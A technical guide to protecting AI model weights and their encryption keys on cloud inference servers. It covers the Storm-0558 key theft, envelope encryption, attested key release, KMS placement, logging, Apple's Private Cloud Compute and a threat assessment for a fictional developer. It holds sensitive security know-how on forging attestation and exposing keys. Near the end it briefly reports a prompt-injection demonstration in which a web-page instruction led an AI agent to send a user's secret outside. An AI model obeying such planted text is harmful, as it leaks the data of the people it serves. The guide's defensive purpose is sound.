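An attacker can pick out a 32-byte encryption key in a terabyte of host memory because a good key is random, while most of the data around it, such as text, program code and tables of records, is repetitive. Shamir and van Someren (1999), in *Playing ‘Hide and Seek’ with Stored Keys*, described efficient ways to locate keys in gigabytes of data, such as the complete file system of a typical PC. Some of their methods were statistical and worked for any kind of key, and others relied on the mathematical structure of keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature system. Smith, of Dartmouth College, likewise observed that an adversary who can look through memory can distinguish keys by their higher entropy, a measure of how unpredictable data is.

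Randomness alone doesn't identify a key, because compressed and encrypted data look random too. Still, Halderman and colleagues recovered disk-encryption keys from memory in 2008, and an operator should assume that anyone with a complete memory image can find an unprotected key in it.

### The Storm-0558 case

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with China. The group had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. It used the key to forge tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in.

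Microsoft's first explanation closely matches the crash-dump risk on an inference server. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), a signing system crashed in April 2021 and the resulting crash dump contained the key. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft, but called this the "most probable mechanism". In March 2024, it corrected several parts of the account:

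| Question | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Did a crash dump contain the key? | Yes | Microsoft had not found one that did |
| What did a timing error in the software do? | It let the key into the dump | It affected only whether the dump could leave the secure environment |
| Was it normal to move dumps out? | Yes, it fitted the standard process | Microsoft's rules did not prohibit it then, but do now |
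| How did the group get the key? | Most probably from the dump | "Operational errors" that let the key out remained the leading hypothesis |

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft had 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attacker with a quantum computer. It told the Board in November 2023 that its September explanation was inaccurate, but took another four months to correct it publicly. The Board wrote that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump more probable than other explanations, but Microsoft itself still favoured a leak through the debugging environment.

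The case therefore shows that Microsoft thought it technically feasible for a key to leak through a crash dump, and that its rules had once allowed dumps to leave the secure environment, but it is not evidence that a key did leak this way. It is also good evidence of the harm missing logs can do. The Board considered losing a key by unknown means far more serious than losing one in a known way, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness.

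Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June 2023 and could then treat any further attempt to use it as the group's work. A developer can't protect stolen weights this way, because a thief who has the encrypted file and its key can decrypt the model offline, without contacting any system that might refuse or raise an alarm.

### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption uses two keys so that the more important one, the key encryption key (KEK), stays in the key management service (KMS). The KEK encrypts a data key, which encrypts the weights. The operator stores the encrypted data key, or "wrapped" key, alongside the encrypted weights. To load the model, a server sends the wrapped key to the KMS, which unwraps it and returns the data key.

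The KMS therefore handles 32 bytes per load instead of a terabyte. The operator can also replace the KEK without touching the weights, by unwrapping the data key and rewrapping it with the new KEK. Replacing the KEK doesn't help if someone has already stolen the data key. To replace the data key, the operator has to re-encrypt the whole terabyte, and any old copy of the file stays readable with the old key.

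Suppose a developer has ten models, each with its own data key, and one KEK for all of them. Stealing a data key lets someone decrypt one model, while stealing the KEK and all the stored files lets them decrypt all ten. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise against using the same KMS key to protect too many copies of a model.

They also warn that a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key, and that weights are large enough for this to matter. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, so a terabyte file needs at least 15 messages, each with a different initialization vector.

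### How a KMS releases a key to a TEE

If a server needed only a password to request the data key, anyone who stole the password could request it too. In attested key release, the KMS instead checks which hardware and software are making the request. With envelope encryption, the exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works like this:

1. The TEE generates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in the TEE.
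2. The hardware signs an attestation report that contains the public key and measurements of the software in the TEE.
3. The TEE sends the report and the wrapped data key to the KMS over a secure connection. Programs on the host pass the messages along but can't read them.
4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with its list of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
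6. The TEE decrypts the data key with its private key, then uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

The signed report must include the public key because the host may be hostile. If the TEE sent the public key separately, the host could combine a genuine report with its own public key, and the KMS would encrypt the data key for the host. When the report includes the public key, swapping it makes the signature invalid. Replaying an old report doesn't help the host either, since only the TEE that requested it had the matching private key.

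The table shows what each part of the system holds during this process:

| Place | Weights | Data key | KEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Wrapped | None |
| Host, outside the TEE | Encrypted | Encrypted | None |
| KMS | None | Plaintext, briefly | Plaintext |
| TEE | Plaintext | Plaintext, until the software erases it | None |

With attested release, a memory image from the host alone would contain no usable key. But attested release only controls who receives the data key. Once the TEE has the key, an attack such as DDRop, which copied the memory of a running confidential virtual machine, could still expose it.

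Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a KMS, decrypting the model requires permission under the KMS's policy rather than knowledge of the key. Anyone who can edit that policy can give themselves permission. An operator's list of people who can decrypt the weights therefore has to include the policy's editors, even if none of them has ever had access to the model.

### Where the KMS should run

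Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS:

| Location | Advantages | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own KMS, in the developer's account | The most convenient option; it may already support attestation | The provider has access to it, and someone who takes over an administrator's account can change the policy |
| A KMS on a machine that the developer owns | An attacker who controls the cloud account can't change the policy | Requests cross an outside network, and the developer has to protect the keys and check attestation reports correctly |
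| A KMS inside the inference service's TEE | The TEE creates the key, which never leaves it | The developer still has to build the KMS securely, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for its keys |

A major reason to use confidential computing on rented servers is to avoid trusting the cloud provider, but a developer who keeps the decryption key in the provider's KMS is trusting the provider with the key. Using that KMS still makes sense for a company that mainly fears outside criminals, since a large provider probably protects keys better than a small company would on its first attempt.

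If a developer distrusts its provider and has engineers who can build a KMS, running one on its own machine is probably the best compromise. Checking attestation reports is the part most likely to go badly wrong. If the KMS accepts a report with an invalid signature, it could release the data key to software that isn't in a TEE.

RAND's 2024 report recommends that models at SL4 or SL5 use a key that the TEE generates and stores, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic read as effectively requiring a KMS inside the TEE. But the report predates TEE.fail and DDRop. Because the TEE lacks permanent storage, one option is to never shut it down and keep the keys in its encrypted memory. Those keys would be exposed to physical attacks on host memory for as long as the TEE ran, whereas a data key needs to be there only during loading. A developer who chooses this design also needs strong physical security.

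For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline, or "cold", and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This suits inference servers because they may load a model once and run it for weeks. But a server that crashes can't reload its weights until a person or an automated system reconnects the KMS.

### Approved code can still have flaws

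An attestation measurement shows the KMS which program the TEE loaded, but not whether that program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several places where approved software might have flaws, including the code that reads incoming data, the code that communicates with the KMS, and general components such as the Linux kernel or PyTorch. If an attacker exploits such a flaw while the program is running, the measurement taken at the start still matches the approved list.

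Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, had a flaw of this general kind. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) reports that the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj diverted data about a PCC server's active requests to another machine, and that Apple paid him $150,000 for the discovery. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), which seems to describe the same flaw, lists every version of the server software before release 5E290.3 as affected. Neither account mentions stolen weights. Apple invites outsiders to inspect its software, but it still approved code with a serious mistake in it.

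If the KMS still accepts the old version after a flaw is fixed, an attacker who controls the host could run that version and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the possible consequences "devastating". Every security update should therefore end with removing the old version's measurement from the approved list. The KMS should also refuse any TEE in debug mode, because that mode could let an attacker monitor the software inside.

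A measurement is also of little use unless someone can connect it to reviewed source code. With a reproducible build, the same source code always produces an identical program. The developer can build the TEE's software and publish the result, and the cloud provider can build it from the same source and compare the two. If an intruder has added code that leaks weights to the developer's version, the two won't match. This works only if every stage is reproducible, including the program, its container and the final TEE image, because even a recorded date can make two builds from the same untampered source differ.

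Where reproducible builds aren't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, though this is likely to take longer and leave more doubt. Neither approach reveals mistakes in the source code itself. Publishing the code shouldn't endanger the model, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting any secrets in the TEE image, and the weights and their key arrive later.

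### What a forged report would undermine

Attested release fails if an attacker can forge a report, as Chuang and colleagues did in TEE.fail. The KMS then encrypts the data key for the attacker, no matter how well the real inference servers protect their memory or how carefully anyone reviewed their software.

Storm-0558 similarly used a stolen signing key to forge tokens. Microsoft's email service accepted them because their signatures were valid. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers record each token they issue and reject any that isn't in their records.

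A KMS could apply the same idea by releasing a data key only when the operator's systems show that a particular server is due to load that model. It could also check the processor's identifier against an inventory of the operator's machines, as Sakurai's TEE Anchor does. An attacker with a forged report would then also have to imitate a listed machine when it is due to load the model. These checks wouldn't stop someone who had taken over such a machine or the system that schedules model loading.

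### Erasing, replacing and isolating keys

An inference server needs the data key only while it is decrypting the weights. If that takes five minutes and the server then runs for 30 days, software that erases the key promptly holds it in memory about 0.01% of the time. The software has to overwrite the key, not just free the memory, and do the same for the temporary private key and any copies made by other parts of the program. Compilers sometimes remove instructions that appear to have no effect, including ones that erase a key, so programmers need functions designed to prevent this.

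A KEK lasts longer, so the operator should replace it regularly. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends frequent, automatic replacement, for example monthly. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The key that Storm-0558 stole had been due for retirement in March 2021. The Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued replacing keys or had automated the process.

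The Board also recommends isolated key storage, for example in a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a dedicated device that stores keys and uses them internally, so other computers can send it data to decrypt without receiving the key. The Board accepts that traditional HSMs may not be practical for some very large services. An HSM should easily handle weight loading, since it only has to unwrap one 32-byte data key each time. It keeps the KEK out of ordinary host memory, but the data key still has to go to the server that decrypts the weights.

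These measures don't protect an already copied encrypted file if the encryption later fails. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores encrypted weights until a key leaks or someone finds a way to break the encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. The statement doesn't establish that anyone can decrypt stored weights or forge an attestation report.

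### Records of key use

A KMS should log every key request, including those it refuses, and every change to its policy. For each key release, the log should record the time, the model, the software measurement and the machine. The operator can then compare the releases with the servers' records. If the servers loaded a model 40 times in a month but the KMS released that model's data key 41 times, the operator needs to explain the extra release.

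Microsoft lacked the logs to determine how Storm-0558 got its key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers keep records of access to such keys while each key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and suggests that ten years or more may be appropriate for the most valuable records. Under the two-year minimum, Microsoft would have had to keep records for the stolen key from 2016 until at least 2025. Keeping records that long is a small burden for a KMS that protects weights, because servers load models much less often than people log in to email.

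Logs are useful only if someone reads them. The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion, through an alert that the department's security team had written for unusual mailbox access. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. A developer who relies on a cloud provider's KMS should find out which logs are included and whether they record access by the provider's own staff, and should send copies of the logs to a system that the KMS's administrators can't change.

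Logs are better at detecting an improper key release than at establishing whether a thief then decrypted a model, because even a complete log can't show what a recipient did with a data key after receiving it.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud

Apple has combined many of these controls in a service for the public, Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It launched PCC in 2024 on its own hardware, and in June 2026 it announced that some PCC requests would run in Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published by Apple, describes a system that uses Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Titan, a Google security chip. The GPUs are Blackwell models, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

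| Area | Apple's control | Risk it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, to which Apple can add entries but not secretly change old ones | Someone substitutes a machine or presents a report from one elsewhere |
| Hardware | At least two roots of trust from independent vendors, for components that could leak user data | An attacker forges reports with one vendor's stolen key |
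| Software | Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish every program | The provider runs altered software |
| Operator access | No privileged access to running systems | An administrator reads memory or changes settings |
| Keys | A separate confidential virtual machine for attested keys, isolated from outside input | A flaw in the software that handles requests exposes the keys |

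A root of trust is a component that the rest of the security checks depend on, such as the part of a processor that signs attestation reports. Requiring two roots of trust from different vendors is a sensible response to attacks like TEE.fail, because a key stolen from an Intel processor would no longer be enough on its own. The ledger serves a similar purpose to TEE Anchor's ownership check, but covers all the service's hardware, not just the processors.

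Apple's treatment of the host is also unusual. Apple writes that it does not rely on confidential computing alone to keep out an attacker who controls the host. It also applies its inspection and access rules to the host's operating system and firmware. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that the two companies have developed an open-source host for this purpose. This should help against attacks like Mior, which begin with a malicious hypervisor. However, the provider must be willing to open its host software to inspection, and a smaller customer may not be able to negotiate that.

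It is too early to judge how well the extension works. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the extension's capacity or locations, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains an independent audit by Ernst & Young of controls over the system that provisions PCC. But the audit covers May 2025 to April 2026, before the extension was announced, so it isn't evidence about the servers at Google.

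The stated aim of Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is to protect user data. NVIDIA also describes its part in the project as keeping users' data and conversations private, and Apple's announcement doesn't discuss theft of the weights. Limits on administrators and checks on hardware should help protect both user data and weights, since a server processes them in the same GPU memory. But PCC also protects user data by not keeping it after a request and by restarting shared inference software after a short time, whereas weights have to stay in memory between requests or be reloaded after each restart.

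In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a user's device checks the server before sending it a request, whereas a developer protecting weights needs a key management service (KMS) to check the server before releasing a data key. Apple's announcement doesn't describe how PCC servers obtain their models. Apple also plans to give outside researchers access to live PCC servers in a special research mode. A developer protecting its weights could offer similar access, but would have to load a dummy model on those servers first.

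## Assessing a server: a worked example

Alder, a fictional company, rents a server with eight Blackwell GPUs from a cloud provider to run its best model. The weights take up 1 TB, which fits in the GPUs' combined 1.5 TB of memory. Alder encrypts the weights file in storage and uses a KMS to control the key. It is considering four configurations:

- **Ordinary:** a normal virtual machine, whose memory the host can read.
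- **CPU only:** TDX or SEV-SNP encrypts the virtual machine's host memory, but the GPUs run in their normal mode.
- **CPU and GPU:** the GPUs run in confidential mode too.
- **Full design:** the same, plus attested key release and strong physical security. The KMS releases the data key only to approved software on a listed machine that is due to load the model. Nobody works on the server alone, and staff inspect it after every repair.

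In the first three configurations, the KMS releases the data key to anyone with the right password. Alder keeps that password on the virtual machine's disk, which the provider's staff can read.

The assessment covers five attackers. The first is another tenant, who rents a virtual machine on the same host or rents the GPUs after Alder. The second is a host administrator, who can log in to the physical machine. The third is a hypervisor operator, who can pause and copy virtual machines through the provider's management tools but can't log in to the host. The fourth is a technician, who can open the case. The fifth has taken over the program that serves the model.

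In the table, "exposed" means nothing in the configuration reliably stops this person. "Protected" means something does, as long as the assumption in the last column holds. "Unsettled" means researchers have beaten part of the protection or haven't tested it. The rows for weights cover only the plaintext copy in the server's memory. Someone who gets the key can also decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted weights file.

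| Attacker | Asset | Ordinary | CPU only | CPU and GPU | Full design | What "protected" assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Weights | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | The hypervisor keeps tenants apart, and GPU memory is empty when the next customer arrives |
| Another tenant | Key | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | The hypervisor keeps tenants apart |
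| Host administrator | Weights | Exposed | Exposed | Protected | Protected | Current firmware and production settings |
| Host administrator | Key | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Protected | The KMS checks reports correctly, and nobody can forge them |
| Hypervisor operator | Weights | Exposed | Exposed | Protected | Protected | Current firmware and production settings |
| Hypervisor operator | Key | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Protected | The KMS checks reports correctly, and nobody can forge them |
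| Technician | Weights | Exposed | Exposed | Unsettled | Protected | The physical controls work every time |
| Technician | Key | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Protected | The physical controls work every time |
| Someone controlling the serving software | Weights | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | |
| Someone controlling the serving software | Key | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Protected | The loader has erased the key, and the KMS won't release it again |

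### What each configuration buys

CPU confidential computing alone doesn't change any of the marks. It encrypts most of the virtual machine's memory, but a GPU in normal mode can't decrypt it, so the weights must pass through memory that the host can read. A hypervisor operator could capture them there while the model loads. A host administrator can also access the GPU's memory while the server is running.

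Turning on the GPUs' confidential mode improves three marks, all for weights. The key is still exposed because the provider's staff can read the password and use it to request the key. Alder would be paying for protected memory while leaving this easier route open.

The full design closes that route. NVIDIA's guide to running proprietary models in confidential virtual machines, updated in June 2026, also makes key release depend on attestation. The KMS should check the CPU as well as the GPUs, which Intel considers more secure than checking only the GPU.

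The technician is marked "unsettled" because interposer attacks exist against host memory, which the weights pass through during loading, and because there are no published tests of the GPU package. Cohere's *Security Model*, an AI developer's account of its own confidential service, also lists attacks that need deep physical access as a residual risk. The full design is marked "protected" only because of locks, inspections and people, so that mark is less reliable against a government that can compel the provider to help.

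The choice of GPU matters here too. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, would have just enough memory to hold the weights. But they belong to the Hopper generation, whose multi-GPU mode doesn't encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise this traffic, though it suggests that suitable monitoring equipment may be hard to get.

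None of the four configurations protects the weights from someone who controls the serving software, because the software needs them in plaintext. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code among the things that confidential computing doesn't address. The key is still worth protecting from this attacker because it is much easier to smuggle out than the weights.

The tenant's marks all depend on the hypervisor keeping the tenant inside their own virtual machine. A tenant who escapes may gain the powers of a host administrator, and Alder should then read the host administrator's rows instead. In the ordinary configuration, one serious hypervisor flaw could therefore expose everything.

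The sixth person to consider is the KMS administrator. NVIDIA's list of unaddressed threats includes a compromised KMS administrator. Under NVIDIA's division of roles, the people who control key release can't administer hosts or virtual machines by default. Alder should follow that rule and require a second person to approve every policy change.

### A stray copy and a debug setting

Suppose Alder chooses the full design, and its staff encrypt the finished weights and upload them. The unencrypted original stays on the training cluster, where 40 engineers can read it. Any of them could copy the model without accessing the inference server, but the marks in the table stay the same because it covers only that server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready. For the riskiest models, they suggest training inside a TEE so that no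 plaintext copy exists outside one.

If the loader saved decrypted weights to the virtual machine's disk to speed up restarts, the host administrator could read them there, and the table would have to change from "protected" to "exposed". An example configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* avoids this by keeping the model's temporary files in memory.

Debug settings can do as much damage. Say an engineer is debugging a test build, but the KMS won't release a key to a virtual machine in debug mode. The engineer adds an exception to the policy, fixes the bug and forgets to remove the exception. The KMS will now release the real key to a machine whose memory the host may be able to read. Four marks change from "protected" to "exposed", because both assets are now exposed to the host administrator and the hypervisor operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic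 warn that if a TEE can decrypt weights in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the TEE.

Engineers under pressure may be similarly tempted to relax the GPU attestation check, which fails in developer mode. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users with mismatched measurements to start the device in production mode, but relaxing the check may be quicker.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the list of services a TEE may contact can be too broad or go out of date when the software changes. An extra permitted destination would give someone who controls the serving software another way to send data out. Alder's own application might also log users' prompts in full, which confidential computing does not prevent.

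### Evidence to request

An assessor shouldn't accept a statement that confidential computing is "enabled" without evidence. Some of that evidence will come from Alder and some from the provider, so a contract should specify who has to supply each part.

| Evidence | What it should contain | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode | New attestation results for the CPU and all eight GPUs, each tied to a fresh random number | A screenshot, an old report, or a result for one GPU |
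| Production settings | Debugging off in the CPU and GPU results; a KMS policy with no debug exceptions | A "temporary" exception with no end date |
| Dumps and snapshots | A policy for the host, virtual machine and GPUs; a record of a blocked attempt | Dumps that go to a vendor; a policy that nobody has tested |
| Firmware | Installed versions, compared with vendors' supported versions and security notices | Versions that predate a relevant fix; a KMS that still accepts them |
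| Key releases | A log entry for every request, matched to the server's record of model loads | An unexplained release; logs that the KMS administrators can edit |
| Physical access | Names, times and reasons for each visit; inspection results | A visit by one person; a shutdown with no matching repair |

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields for several of these points, including whether secure boot is on, the debug status and the random number. If Alder used Hopper's multi-GPU mode, the evidence should also cover the four switches that connect the GPUs, which NVIDIA includes in attestation.

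NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* shows which firmware versions and modes work together. It also warns that Hopper server firmware 1.8.0 or later can't be rolled back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Alder should try updates on a spare machine first, since it may not be able to undo one that goes wrong.

Successful tests are weak evidence by themselves. NVIDIA's example configuration has a field for positive and negative tests, but the entry lists four successes: the virtual machine starts, attestation succeeds, the key service releases a test key, and the model answers requests. All four could happen even if the key service released keys to anyone. The example also gives each virtual machine a single GPU, so Alder couldn't copy it for a model that needs several.

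NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* is more useful here because most of its tests are meant to fail. Staff change the number of virtual processors, substitute an unapproved disk image or take a GPU out of confidential mode, then check that no key arrives. They also try to open a remote login or dump the virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA suggests a non-sensitive test key for the successful case, but Alder should use one in every test so that a failed control doesn't expose the real model.

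An assessor who has time for only one test should probably ask Alder to start an unapproved image and request a key. This test is quick, and it checks the control that most of the full design's advantage depends on. Alder should repeat the tests after every firmware update and policy change.

### When the defenders can't read memory either

Alder's monitoring detects the server contacting an unfamiliar address. An investigator could ask the provider to pause an ordinary virtual machine and copy its memory. With a confidential virtual machine, the copy would be ciphertext at best, and saving it for later wouldn't help because the processor never gives out the key.

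In *00SEVen*, Schwarz and Rossow (2024) call these protections "a double-edged sword". Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty with TDX in *TETD*. Alder could install an ordinary forensic tool inside the virtual machine, but an intruder who controls the kernel could feed the tool false data. The tool would also let its operator read the weights.

Losing access to memory can change what an investigation concludes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun examine one fictional incident from the perspectives of the company that deployed a model, the model's provider and an outside regulator, and show that the three can support different conclusions because their access differs. Alder might be able to establish that the server contacted a strange address, but not which program made the connection.

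Approved logging is the simplest substitute. In NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, operators receive measurements of health, speed and errors, but no prompts, replies, weights or keys. Records of attestation and key release include the virtual machine's identity, the software version, the decision and the reason for any failure. These records would show Alder whether someone had requested a key that night.

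The drawback is that Alder has to decide in advance what to record. An intruder who controls the serving software can also falsify what it reports. Logs from the KMS and the network are more trustworthy because they come from other machines, so Alder should rely on those first.

**Attested diagnostics** can answer questions that logs don't. Schwarz and Rossow's system puts a small program, called an agent, inside the confidential virtual machine. SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels, and the system uses two of them:

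1. The agent runs at the highest level and the operating system at a lower one, so an intruder who controls the operating system can't alter the agent.
2. The virtual machine's owner connects through an encrypted channel, and an attestation report proves that the agent is genuine.
3. The agent pauses the operating system and locks it, so the hypervisor can't restart it during the analysis.
4. The owner's computer requests pages of memory and interprets them.

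Over a local network, ten common checks had median times of 69 to 204 milliseconds, on average 20% longer than the same checks made through the hypervisor of an ordinary virtual machine. The system detected four rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. In the test closest to Alder's problem, it traced a suspicious network connection to the program responsible in about 122 milliseconds. The trusted code inside the virtual machine is about 13,300 lines long, far shorter than a full operating system, and causes no slowdown when not in use.

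Schwarz and Rossow assume that the intruder and the cloud provider aren't working together. If they were, the hypervisor could delay the agent and warn the intruder to remove the evidence. The prototype works only with Linux on AMD processors and examines the virtual machine's memory and processor registers, not GPU memory. *RealmEye* (2026) addresses the same problem for Arm's confidential virtual machines.

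For Alder, the larger worry is that anyone who can connect to this agent as the owner can read any page of memory, including one that contains a key. Copying all of memory this way would be slow. In the fastest encrypted test, one page took 0.16 milliseconds, so a terabyte of host memory, about 244 million pages, would take roughly 11 hours with the service paused.

Alder would do better with an agent that answers only a fixed list of questions, such as which programs are running and which of them have network connections open. Schwarz and Rossow's prototype doesn't work this way, so Alder would have to build one. This agent would be less flexible, because answering a question not on the list would require a new version of the agent, a new approved measurement and a restart, which would erase the memory the investigator wanted to examine.

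**Recorded disclosure** controls what leaves the TEE during an investigation. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system built to protect users' data. Before any of that data leaves the TEE, CORDE records its exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that runs in a separate TEE. It sends the data only after the log confirms the entry. If the provider later alters or deletes an entry, the user gets an error when they retrieve their records.

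In a demonstration, a malicious instruction on a web page caused an AI agent to send a user's secret to an outside address. The user found the request in the log and complained. A second AI agent then examined the saved conversation inside the TEE and sent the provider a report that identified the instruction but left out the secret. On a benchmark of tasks that often call outside services, the recording added 0.44% to completion time.

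Alder could use the same approach for its own diagnostic reports, so that nobody could take information out of the TEE without leaving a record. But CORDE records disclosures without blocking them. That helps a user who finds a leaked password in the log and can change it. Alder can't recall leaked weights, so it would need to block anything larger than a short report and have a second person review each report before release. An AI investigator can also miss the cause of a problem or include something in its report that it should have left out.

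Someone will eventually want to restart the server. NVIDIA's emergency procedure lets the platform operator replace a virtual machine to restore service, but doesn't give the operator any keys. If the replacement's software differs from the approved version, the KMS withholds the production key until someone reviews and registers the new version.

A restart also destroys any evidence in memory. Before restarting, Alder should cut the server's outside connections, save the KMS and network logs, and ask the agent its questions. If the answers confirm that an intruder controlled the serving software, Alder has to use the network records to work out how much data could have left. If those records are missing, it should assume that the intruder has the weights.
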